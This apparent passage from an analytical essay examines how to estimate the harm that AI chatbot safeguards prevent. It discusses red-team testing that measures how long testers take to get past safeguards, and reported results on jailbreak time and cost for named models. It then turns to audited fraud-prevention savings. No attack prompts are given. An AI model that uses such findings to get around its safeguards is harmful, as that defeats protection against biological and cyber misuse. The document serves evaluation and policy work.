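The equation for p₂ assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however long the safeguards delay them. If each request took a month to get through, p₂ would fall below p₀, and the protected assistant would seem to make the world safer than having no assistant. A real attacker would probably give up and use the internet instead, so the safeguards in the example can prevent at most about 50 − 10 = 40 units.

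### How long safeguards hold up a tester

To measure E(r), threat experts write a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the protected assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

A tester who doesn't try hard makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. Contractors could not own shares in the company, since they might then want the release to go ahead. Members of the public could also take part, but the company would pay them only for successes.

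Account bans need a separate test because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that made the older model reliably answer biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the newer model. Basic attacks that were already widely available still worked on some other recent systems, and protection was often much weaker for requests outside biology. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.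 More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so p₁ can rise from one model to the next without any increase in E(r).

Later results are just as mixed. The institute took six hours to develop an attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI measures how much money an attack takes rather than how much time. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

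Seven hours is the time needed to find one attack that works on most requests, whereas E(r) is the total delay over a whole project. Suppose a novice takes 20 times as long as the institute's experts, or about 18 working days, and can then use the same method for every request. An attacker with 90 days still has 72 for the project. If the chance of success rises linearly between the points in the table, the average with the protected assistant is about 4.1%. R₂ is then 41, and the safeguards prevent 9 units. With the older model, the same novice would lose less than half a day, and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing. So a 40-fold increase in the effort needed to find an attack would reduce the expected damage by less than a fifth.

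In the original example the safeguards do much better, because the attacker loses a day on every request. A company can get closer to this by making attackers start again. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the attacks it has discovered, and buys attacks on the black market when a novice could afford them. OpenAI's safety report on a later model, *GPT-5.6*, describes a similar effort. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for attacks that work on many requests, and planned to keep searching after release. That figure measures the company's effort rather than how long an attacker would need.

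### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes the same number of attempts per year whichever assistant is available. This is doubtful, because an assistant that makes an attack look feasible could lead people to try who wouldn't have tried without it. If an unprotected assistant doubled the number of attempts, R₁ would be 100 and the safeguards would prevent 85 units instead of 35. If the protected assistant also doubled attempts, R₂ would be 30 and the uplift would be 20 instead of 5, even though each attacker's chance of success would be unchanged.

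| Version of the example | R₀ | R₁ | R₂ | Harm prevented | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| Attackers find a reusable method in 18 days | 10 | 50 | 41 | 9 | 31 |
| Unprotected assistant doubles attempts | 10 | 100 | 15 | 85 | 5 |
| Both versions of the assistant double attempts | 10 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Experts double a and D to be cautious | 40 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 20 |

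The last row shows how a prevention figure taken from a safety case can mislead. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and propose choosing inputs that overstate the risk. That is sensible when a company is deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because mistakes will tend to make the company too careful. But a higher a or D raises the estimate of harm prevented as well as the estimate of harm that remains. Here the cautious inputs quadruple the estimated harm prevented, although the safeguards are no better. Cautious testing lowers that estimate instead, because testers who are more skilled than real attackers make E(r) too short.

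The model also assumes that an assistant affects the risk only through time. Attackers need money, materials, manual skill and the nerve to continue, and extra weeks don't necessarily provide any of these. Some novices in the Active Site trial spent their time on the wrong materials. A ban can also do more than delay an attacker. The developer in the safety case reports the worst offenders to the police, and an arrest would end the attempt, but the model would count only the days needed to open a new account. In such cases, safeguards prevent more harm than the model implies.

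Delays do little to stop patient attackers. In the example, the quarter of attackers who will spend 270 days cause two-thirds of the damage that still occurs when the assistant has safeguards. If experts have underestimated how many attackers are that patient, the safeguards prevent a smaller share of the damage than the model's estimate. There is hardly any evidence about how long attackers would persist, so f(t) may be the least reliable input after the number of attempts.

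Attempts also aren't independent, although the model assumes they are. If somebody publishes a way round the safeguards, every attacker can use it. Suppose this happens in one year out of ten and makes the safeguards useless for that whole year. The expected damage could then be 50 units in that year and about 11 in each of the others. The average would still be 15, but a company that tested its safeguards in an ordinary year would estimate only about 11.

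Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers needed time to use the help. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would therefore act in time. This works only if attacks are slow. Somebody who could cause serious harm in a few days, or with a handful of requests, could do so before the developer responded. The method is also harder to apply when there are many routes to harm, because no list of test requests can represent them all. Both problems seem likely to arise with cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing particularly easy malware tasks, reasoning that users who can't get help with those probably can't get help with harder ones. They leave fast attacks as an open question.

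Other defences also change the result. A vaccine stockpile that halved D would halve the harm that the safeguards prevent, from 35 units to 17.5, although the chatbot would work as before. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than no model. It is useful for showing which inputs matter. But most of those inputs are expert guesses, and even a precise measurement of E(r) leaves the result uncertain if we don't know whether there are ten attempts a year or one.

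### Experts' forecasts of an epidemic

The alternative is to ask experts for the final estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in various scenarios.

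The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also took a set of precautions. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths per year, although the precautions would prevent none in more than 99 years out of 100.

These three numbers aren't R₀, R₁ and R₂, because the 0.3% doesn't describe a world without AI. It is the experts' forecast for 2028, including whatever AI they expected to exist then.

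AI companies' safeguards also can't be credited with the whole 0.85 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included three precautions: protection against attempts to get round a model's safeguards, a requirement that leading models have closed weights (so that nobody can download them), and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Only the first is the kind of safeguard a company adds to its chatbot. Closed weights would prevent attackers from switching to a leading model they can run on their own computers, which no single company's filter can do, and screening could stop an attacker who had never used AI.

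The AI measures also overlap with screening, so how much credit they get would depend on whether they were counted before or after it. The same is true of a filter and refusal training that stop many of the same requests.

Forecasters may also read more into a scenario than it states. In a world where major economies have passed laws on DNA screening, people probably take laboratory safety more seriously in general. If the experts allowed for that, some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is not due to the listed precautions.

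### How accurate are the forecasters?

One year without an epidemic would hardly show whether 0.3% or 1.25% was the better forecast. But forecasters can also predict things that researchers will soon measure, and their accuracy on those predictions is some evidence of how reliable their epidemic forecasts are.

The Active Site trial provided such a test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of the trial's novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

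| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The people who knew most about laboratory work made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. However, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

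About 21 of the 77 novices with models would have finished at a success rate of 27%, but only four did. The forecasts imply that refusing to help would prevent 15 successes per 100 novices, but the trial found no such benefit, and the top of its 95% interval was about 7 per 100. A company that had used the forecasts to estimate the harm its refusals prevent would very probably have overestimated it.

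The trial lowered the median forecast of an epidemic only slightly. Before the trial, the median risk for 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers.

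Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a more worrying trial result would change their estimates. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% without them, the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Forecasters therefore thought that a fivefold effect in the laboratory would go with roughly a doubling of the real risk. This is only a judgement, but it is a reason not to multiply a risk estimate by the result of an uplift trial. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate in the group with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

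Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Most of the experts in the first survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Because the later group instead overestimated what novices could do with models in a laboratory, no single correction would fix both errors.

The troubleshooting test also raises doubts about forecasts for hypothetical scenarios. The median expert in the first survey thought the risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if AI passed that test by early 2026. AI had passed it before the second survey began, yet that survey's median forecast was still 0.3%. The second survey asked different people and used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the fivefold increase that experts had predicted did not appear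 in forecasts made after AI passed the test. The forecast fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is also hypothetical, so it is better evidence that experts think precautions would help than of how much harm they would prevent.

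## Audited savings and the incentive to inflate them

Payments leave records, so auditors can examine estimates of prevented fraud in a way they cannot examine estimates of how many epidemics a safeguard will prevent. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is an unusually well-documented example. Since June 2011, its Fraud Prevention System has run predictive models on claims from doctors and other providers before Medicare pays them. The system sends suspicious billing patterns, called leads, to contractors who investigate. By law, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had to report the system's savings for each of its first three years, and the inspector general of its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had to certify them.

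### What the auditors certified

CMS's *Fraud Prevention System First Implementation Year* (2012) reports savings of $115.4 million at a cost of $34.7 million, a return of 3.3 to 1. The inspector general could not determine whether the savings were accurate. More than half, $68.2 million, was the full value of cases that contractors had referred to law enforcement. CMS had assumed that the government would recover all of it, although prosecutors can decline a case or settle for less. CMS had also assumed that every claim from a provider it expelled would have been improper. The auditors looked at one expelled provider and found that some of its patients later got the same type of service from other providers, so Medicare was probably still paying for some of that care.

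From the second year, CMS multiplied the savings it had identified by adjustment factors based on past results to get "adjusted savings", the part of a claimed saving that it can reasonably expect to recover or avoid. The table's second-year figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings*, and the third-year figures come from the same office's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015). The contractors' totals come from the office's follow-up audit, *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017). The 5.2 and 9.7 in the last row are calculated from the other figures.

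| | July 2011 to June 2012 | October 2012 to September 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings that contractors credited to the system | Not given | $299 million | $586 million |
| Identified savings | $115.4 million, not certified | $210.7 million | $454.0 million |
| Adjusted savings | None | $54.2 million | $133.2 million |
| Adjusted savings per dollar spent | None | $1.34 | $2.84 |
| Identified savings per dollar spent | $3.30 | $5.20 | $9.70 |

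The size of the adjustment depends on what CMS did about each suspicious provider. These are the figures for 2014.

| Action | Identified | Share counted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring a case to law enforcement | $142.3 million | 6% | $8.4 million |
| Demanding repayment | $134.8 million | 15% | $20.8 million |
| Expelling a provider | $135.6 million | 55% | $75.2 million |
| Holding claims for review before payment | $24.0 million | 59% | $14.2 million |
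| Suspending payments | $9.8 million | 96% | $9.5 million |
| Rejecting or denying claims automatically | $7.5 million | 69% | $5.1 million |

The first two rows show attempts to recover money Medicare had already paid. They make up 61% of the identified savings, but CMS expected to get back only about 11% of that money. It counted 59% of the payments it stopped in advance as savings. Stopping a claim didn't always save its full value, because some providers resubmitted rejected claims and Medicare eventually paid them.

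If CMS had used the 6% factor for law enforcement referrals in the first year, the $68.2 million would have been about $4 million. Total savings would have fallen to about $51 million and the return from 3.3 to about 1.5, without any correction to the other items.

Even the certified savings were mostly forecasts. Of the $133.2 million, $104.4 million was money that CMS expected to recover or avoid spending later. In the first year the auditors certified that a figure was accurate, but by the third they certified that CMS had "reasonably estimated" it.

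### Crediting one lead among several

Investigators often have several reasons to suspect a provider, such as a patient's complaint, their own data analysis and a lead from the system. In 2014, CMS told contractors to credit the system with all the savings from a case if its lead had corroborated, augmented or expedited the investigation. One contractor had opened a case from its own analysis and was already taking action when an analyst found a lead from the system about the same provider and added it to the file. The contractor credited the system with the full $981,000 in savings. The auditors rejected this and similar claims, worth $132 million in 2014 and $89 million in the second year.

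The auditors accepted cases in which the system's lead had added something new, but they did not divide the credit among sources. In one investigation, the system identified two suspicious providers beyond those other sources had found. Nobody could work out how much of the $16 million in identified savings was due to the system, so the auditors counted all of it.

Of the $133.2 million in adjusted savings, $85.8 million came from actions that the system started or directly brought about, and $47.4 million came from investigations it contributed to. Leaving out the second group would reduce the return from $2.84 to $1.83 per dollar. The lower figure may understate the return, since some of those investigations could have failed without a lead from the system.

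The auditors asked whether the system had contributed to each action, which is easier to establish than whether the action would have happened without it. A complaint might have exposed the same provider three months later. If other sources would have produced about 65% of the certified savings anyway, the system only broke even. Adjusted savings are therefore more realistic than identified savings, but they still do not measure net prevented harm.

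Shared credit was also a problem for a well-known claim about terrorism. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said that surveillance had helped stop 54 terrorist plots. By Alexander's own breakdown, 12 of the 54 cases involved support for terrorism, such as sending money, and only 13 had any connection to the United States.

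The total of 54 also combined two programmes, the phone records and another that targeted the communications of foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed both in 2014. It found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In one case they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board was much more positive about the other programme, which had provided the first clue to unknown suspects or plots in about 30 cases. Surveillance had achieved something, but the public could not tell from the total that the phone records, which were the subject of the debate, had contributed very little.

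### Which figure to use and which to publicise

CMS told the auditors that it would keep basing decisions about expanding the system mainly on identified savings. It argued that recovering money depends on many other processes, and that the system has benefits that are hard to measure, such as deterring fraud. The auditors replied that identified savings do not show the true return on investment, because CMS recovers, or avoids paying, only part of that money.

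Identified savings are useful for judging how well the system detects fraud, because it has still found a fraudulent clinic even if prosecutors decline the case. But a decision to spend more on the system should depend on how much money Medicare will keep as a result. Deterrence could justify spending more than the adjusted figure alone would, but identified savings don't measure deterrence either.

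Comparing adjusted savings with identified savings is more useful than relying on either figure alone. In the 2017 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General suggested that low adjusted savings relative to identified savings may be a sign that a model flags providers too late, after they have spent the money. CMS could not compare the two figures for each of its 89 models because it couldn't trace savings to the model that produced the lead. It judged models partly by the share of their leads that investigators considered suspicious, although many such leads came to nothing. CMS agreed to start using adjusted savings as well, and said a new version of the system could trace savings to individual models.

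CMS publicized the larger figures. CMS (2014) announced that the system had identified or prevented more than $210 million in its second year, but did not mention the certified $54.2 million. CMS (2015) announced $820 million over three years and a 10-to-1 return for 2014, and also omitted the adjusted savings. The $820 million includes savings from the first year, which the inspector general had been unable to verify.

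Sweeney, writing for the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, points out in *Editor's Corner* that CMS had explained the difference between the two figures in its report to Congress. Sweeney also examined a broader claim that CMS had saved $42 billion in two years through all its work against fraud and improper payments. Of that, $24.8 billion came from reviewing claims before payment. Government auditors had been unable to verify such savings, partly because contractors calculated them differently. Two contractors used the amount that providers billed, which can be three or four times what Medicare allows. If a provider bills $1,000 for a service with a $300 limit, blocking the claim saves at most $300, but these contractors would have reported $1,000.

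More recently, CMS reported Medicare savings of $41.9 billion for fiscal year 2025, a return of 22.3 to 1. It attributes 68% of the savings to cost avoidance, so about $28 billion of the total is an estimate of payments that never happened.

### How to estimate a saving

The UK Government's *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), published in May with Australia's fraud prevention centre and an international forum of public bodies, explains how to make such estimates more carefully. An analyst first estimates what would have happened without the control, usually starting from the current rate of fraud and error. The most reliable way to find that rate is to check a random sample of payments against outside evidence. The analyst can then assume that the rate would have stayed the same, ask experts how it would have changed, fit a statistical model, or compare the scheme with a similar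 one that lacks the control.

A baseline that counts only the fraud officials already know about can be very misleading. One UK grant scheme reported hardly any fraud or error in its first year. New checks in the second year revealed that the rate had been 55%, and after the checks had run for a year it was down to 2%. The scheme reported savings of £422 million, but if it had used the first year's reports as the baseline, the checks would have seemed to prevent almost nothing.

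To estimate the control's effect, the framework next recommends working out what share of the loss each cause is responsible for, then how much of that cause the control will remove. The analyst can usually count savings for at most two years, because predictions of what people would have done without the control get less reliable with time, but a scheme with a fixed end date can count savings until that date.

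An invented subsidy for green homes illustrates the method. The scheme runs for five years and loses 10% of its spending to fraud and error. A paper claim form causes 80% of the losses, and officials expect a digital form to be 90% effective against them, so it should prevent 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the total. It starts halfway through the second year. Without it, the scheme would lose $10.8 million in the rest of that year and $23.3 million, $25.2 million and $27.2 million in the following three. The estimated saving is

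72% × $86.5 million = $62.28 million

The framework gives the total as $54.53 million at one point, but its yearly figures add up to $62.28 million, the total used to calculate the return. Readers can spot the error only because the framework includes the yearly figures.

The 10%, 80% and 90% figures and the savings period are all judgements. The next table shows the results of changing them one at a time and then all together. The digital form costs $7.01 million.

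| Version of the example | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $62.3 million | $8.90 |
| Baseline loss of 5% instead of 10% | $31.1 million | $4.40 |
| Paper form causes 50% of losses instead of 80% | $38.9 million | $5.60 |
| Digital form is 60% effective instead of 90% | $41.5 million | $5.90 |
| Savings count for two years instead of three and a half | $33.6 million | $4.80 |
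| All four changes | $7.0 million | $1.00 |

None of the changes is extreme, but together they turn an excellent investment into one that barely pays for itself. An official could honestly choose the first row to win approval for the digital form, or the last row to justify cancelling it.

Double counting can be just as serious. The scheme also hires staff to recover half of the money it has wrongly paid. Over five years it would lose $117.3 million without either measure, so the staff alone would recover about $58.7 million. Adding the digital form's $62.3 million gives $121 million, which is more than the scheme would have lost. The framework avoids this by counting the measures in order. The digital form prevents $62.3 million in losses, and the staff recover half of the remaining $55 million, or $27.5 million. The combined saving is about $90 million. This total is the same whichever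 measure the analyst counts first, but each measure's share of it changes, as with a chatbot's filter and refusal training.

A control can also lose its reported savings without becoming less useful. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions credited identity checks with saving £140 million a year until 2022/23, when it reclassified them as part of normal business. The checks presumably still stop the same frauds, but they no longer count towards the department's reported counter-fraud savings. Someone looking only at those savings might conclude that the department was preventing less fraud.

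### Britain's review panel

The framework recommends that a panel of independent experts review the method behind each estimate. Britain already has such a panel, which includes economists and statisticians and meets every quarter. It keeps a collection of approved methods for other public bodies to use. The framework also recommends measuring fraud again after a control takes effect and having the panel confirm or reduce the original estimate based on the new evidence.

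Since 2022/23, government departments have needed the panel's approval for all estimated or modelled savings, and they can no longer count errors that ordinary controls prevent. According to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Cross-Government Fraud Landscape Report 2022/23 and 2023/24* (2026), reported prevention fell from £334 million to £201 million in the first year of the new rules, mainly because of the change. The authority removed prevented fraud and error from its chart of trends since 2019/20 because comparing the years would have been misleading. Some of the £133 million difference may have been real savings from ordinary controls that departments could no longer count, so the fall doesn't prove that the earlier figure was inflated by that amount.

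The next year's rise is also hard to interpret. Reported prevention doubled to £413 million, but the money departments saved by stopping specific payments hardly changed.

| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific payments stopped | £160 million | £159 million |
| Modelled savings | £41 million | £254 million |
| Total | £201 million | £413 million |

The entire increase came from modelled savings. Of these, £53 million came from an existing control on free prescriptions, whose savings nobody had measured before. The panel's approval makes the modelled savings more credible, but it does not mean departments prevented twice as much fraud as the year before.

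Reviewing savings claims has not made the announcements about them much more informative. The Cabinet Office announced savings of £7.53 billion for 2024/25 and compared them with the cost of 230,000 nurses (Markson, 2026, *Counter-fraud function delivers £7.5bn savings across public sector*). The total combines prevention with recovery, so readers can't tell how much of it relies on a counterfactual. The US Treasury similarly announced more than $4 billion in "prevented and recovered" payments for 2024 and partly credited machine learning (Government Executive, 2024).

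### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

The framework warns that officials may manipulate savings figures when funding depends on them, and that financial targets can push staff towards the savings that are easiest to achieve. British departments still have financial targets that count prevented fraud. In 2023/24 they beat a combined target of £331 million by about £10 million, excluding one-off events. There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the result, but a change in modelling assumptions could easily add £10 million to the savings.

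CMS publicised a higher savings figure even though it had a lower, certified one. Sweeney attributes this partly to pressure from lawmakers, who wanted to see a return on the money spent. No comparable case involving an AI company seems to be public, so claims about these companies' motives are mostly inferred from their situation.

Several of those motives favour high figures. A company that sells an AI fraud detector will attract more customers if the detector appears to save more money. A chatbot developer can use a high figure to persuade regulators that its voluntary safeguards work, or investors that its product won't lead to expensive scandals. The developer's safety team may need a high figure to defend its budget. For example, a large estimate of prevented harm would help whoever has to justify the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring.

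Companies can also have reasons to report low figures. A company that says it prevented a million frauds admits that its model could help people commit them. That is embarrassing, and lawyers could use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A company that wants to remove an expensive safeguard has a reason to argue that the safeguard prevents very little harm.

The same company could therefore report a high number of blocked attempts and a low estimate of how much its model helps attackers. Both might be accurate, but multiplying them might give a small estimate of prevented harm, which the company has no obvious reason to publish.

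A company can publish an inflated figure without lying. Suppose a safeguard prevents $10 million of harm, and five defensible methods give estimates of $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $50 million. A company that tries all five and publishes the highest will report five times the true benefit, even though each calculation is reasonable. A company embarrassed by misuse could just as honestly publish the $2 million estimate.

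No AI company appears to have published an independent audit of how much harm its safeguards have prevented. Waymo comes closest for AI systems in general, since researchers funded by insurers made their own estimate of how much less often its cars crash. For chatbots, the UK AI Security Institute tests how hard safeguards are to defeat, but it doesn't certify estimates of prevented harm.

An auditor could check parts of such an estimate today, including how many distinct attempts a filter blocked and what share of them were harmful. It would be much harder to check how many of the blocked people would have succeeded without the filter, or how many went elsewhere. CMS can eventually find out whether it recovered an overpayment, but a chatbot company has no equivalent record.

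### Rules for reporting prevented harm

These cases suggest rules an AI company could adopt without waiting for a regulator. It should settle its method before it sees the results, including how long savings count and how to divide credit among safeguards. CMS's contractors had only loose instructions about credit, and over two years they attributed $221 million in savings to a system that had not contributed to them. If the method has to change, the company should recalculate the earlier figures or, like the Public Sector Fraud Authority, stop presenting the figures as a trend.

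The company should also publish raw and adjusted figures with equal prominence. The British report does this for its financial targets, giving £914 million in total savings alongside £341 million without one-off events. Prevented losses should be reported separately from recovered money, because only prevented losses depend entirely on a counterfactual. Every figure also needs a baseline. The claim about 54 plots would have been far more informative if officials had estimated what investigators would have achieved without each programme.

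For the filter in the first section, a report that followed these rules would give the gross figure of $1,000,000 and the net figure of $400,000 side by side. It would also name the baseline and warn that the filter does more harm than good if the assumed chance of success is ten times too high. Such a report would be less impressive than an announcement of 10,000 blocked attacks, but more useful to readers.

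Finally, the company should later check its forecasts, which is possible only if it starts keeping the right records early. In the first year, CMS could not say how much money it had recovered through its leads, because it had not required contractors to record which source led to each recovery. A chatbot company could plan to compare its banned accounts with those its rivals have caught. If the comparison suggested that 70% of the harm had moved elsewhere, instead of the 50% it had forecast, the company would have to cut its estimate of net prevented harm from $400,000 to $200,000.
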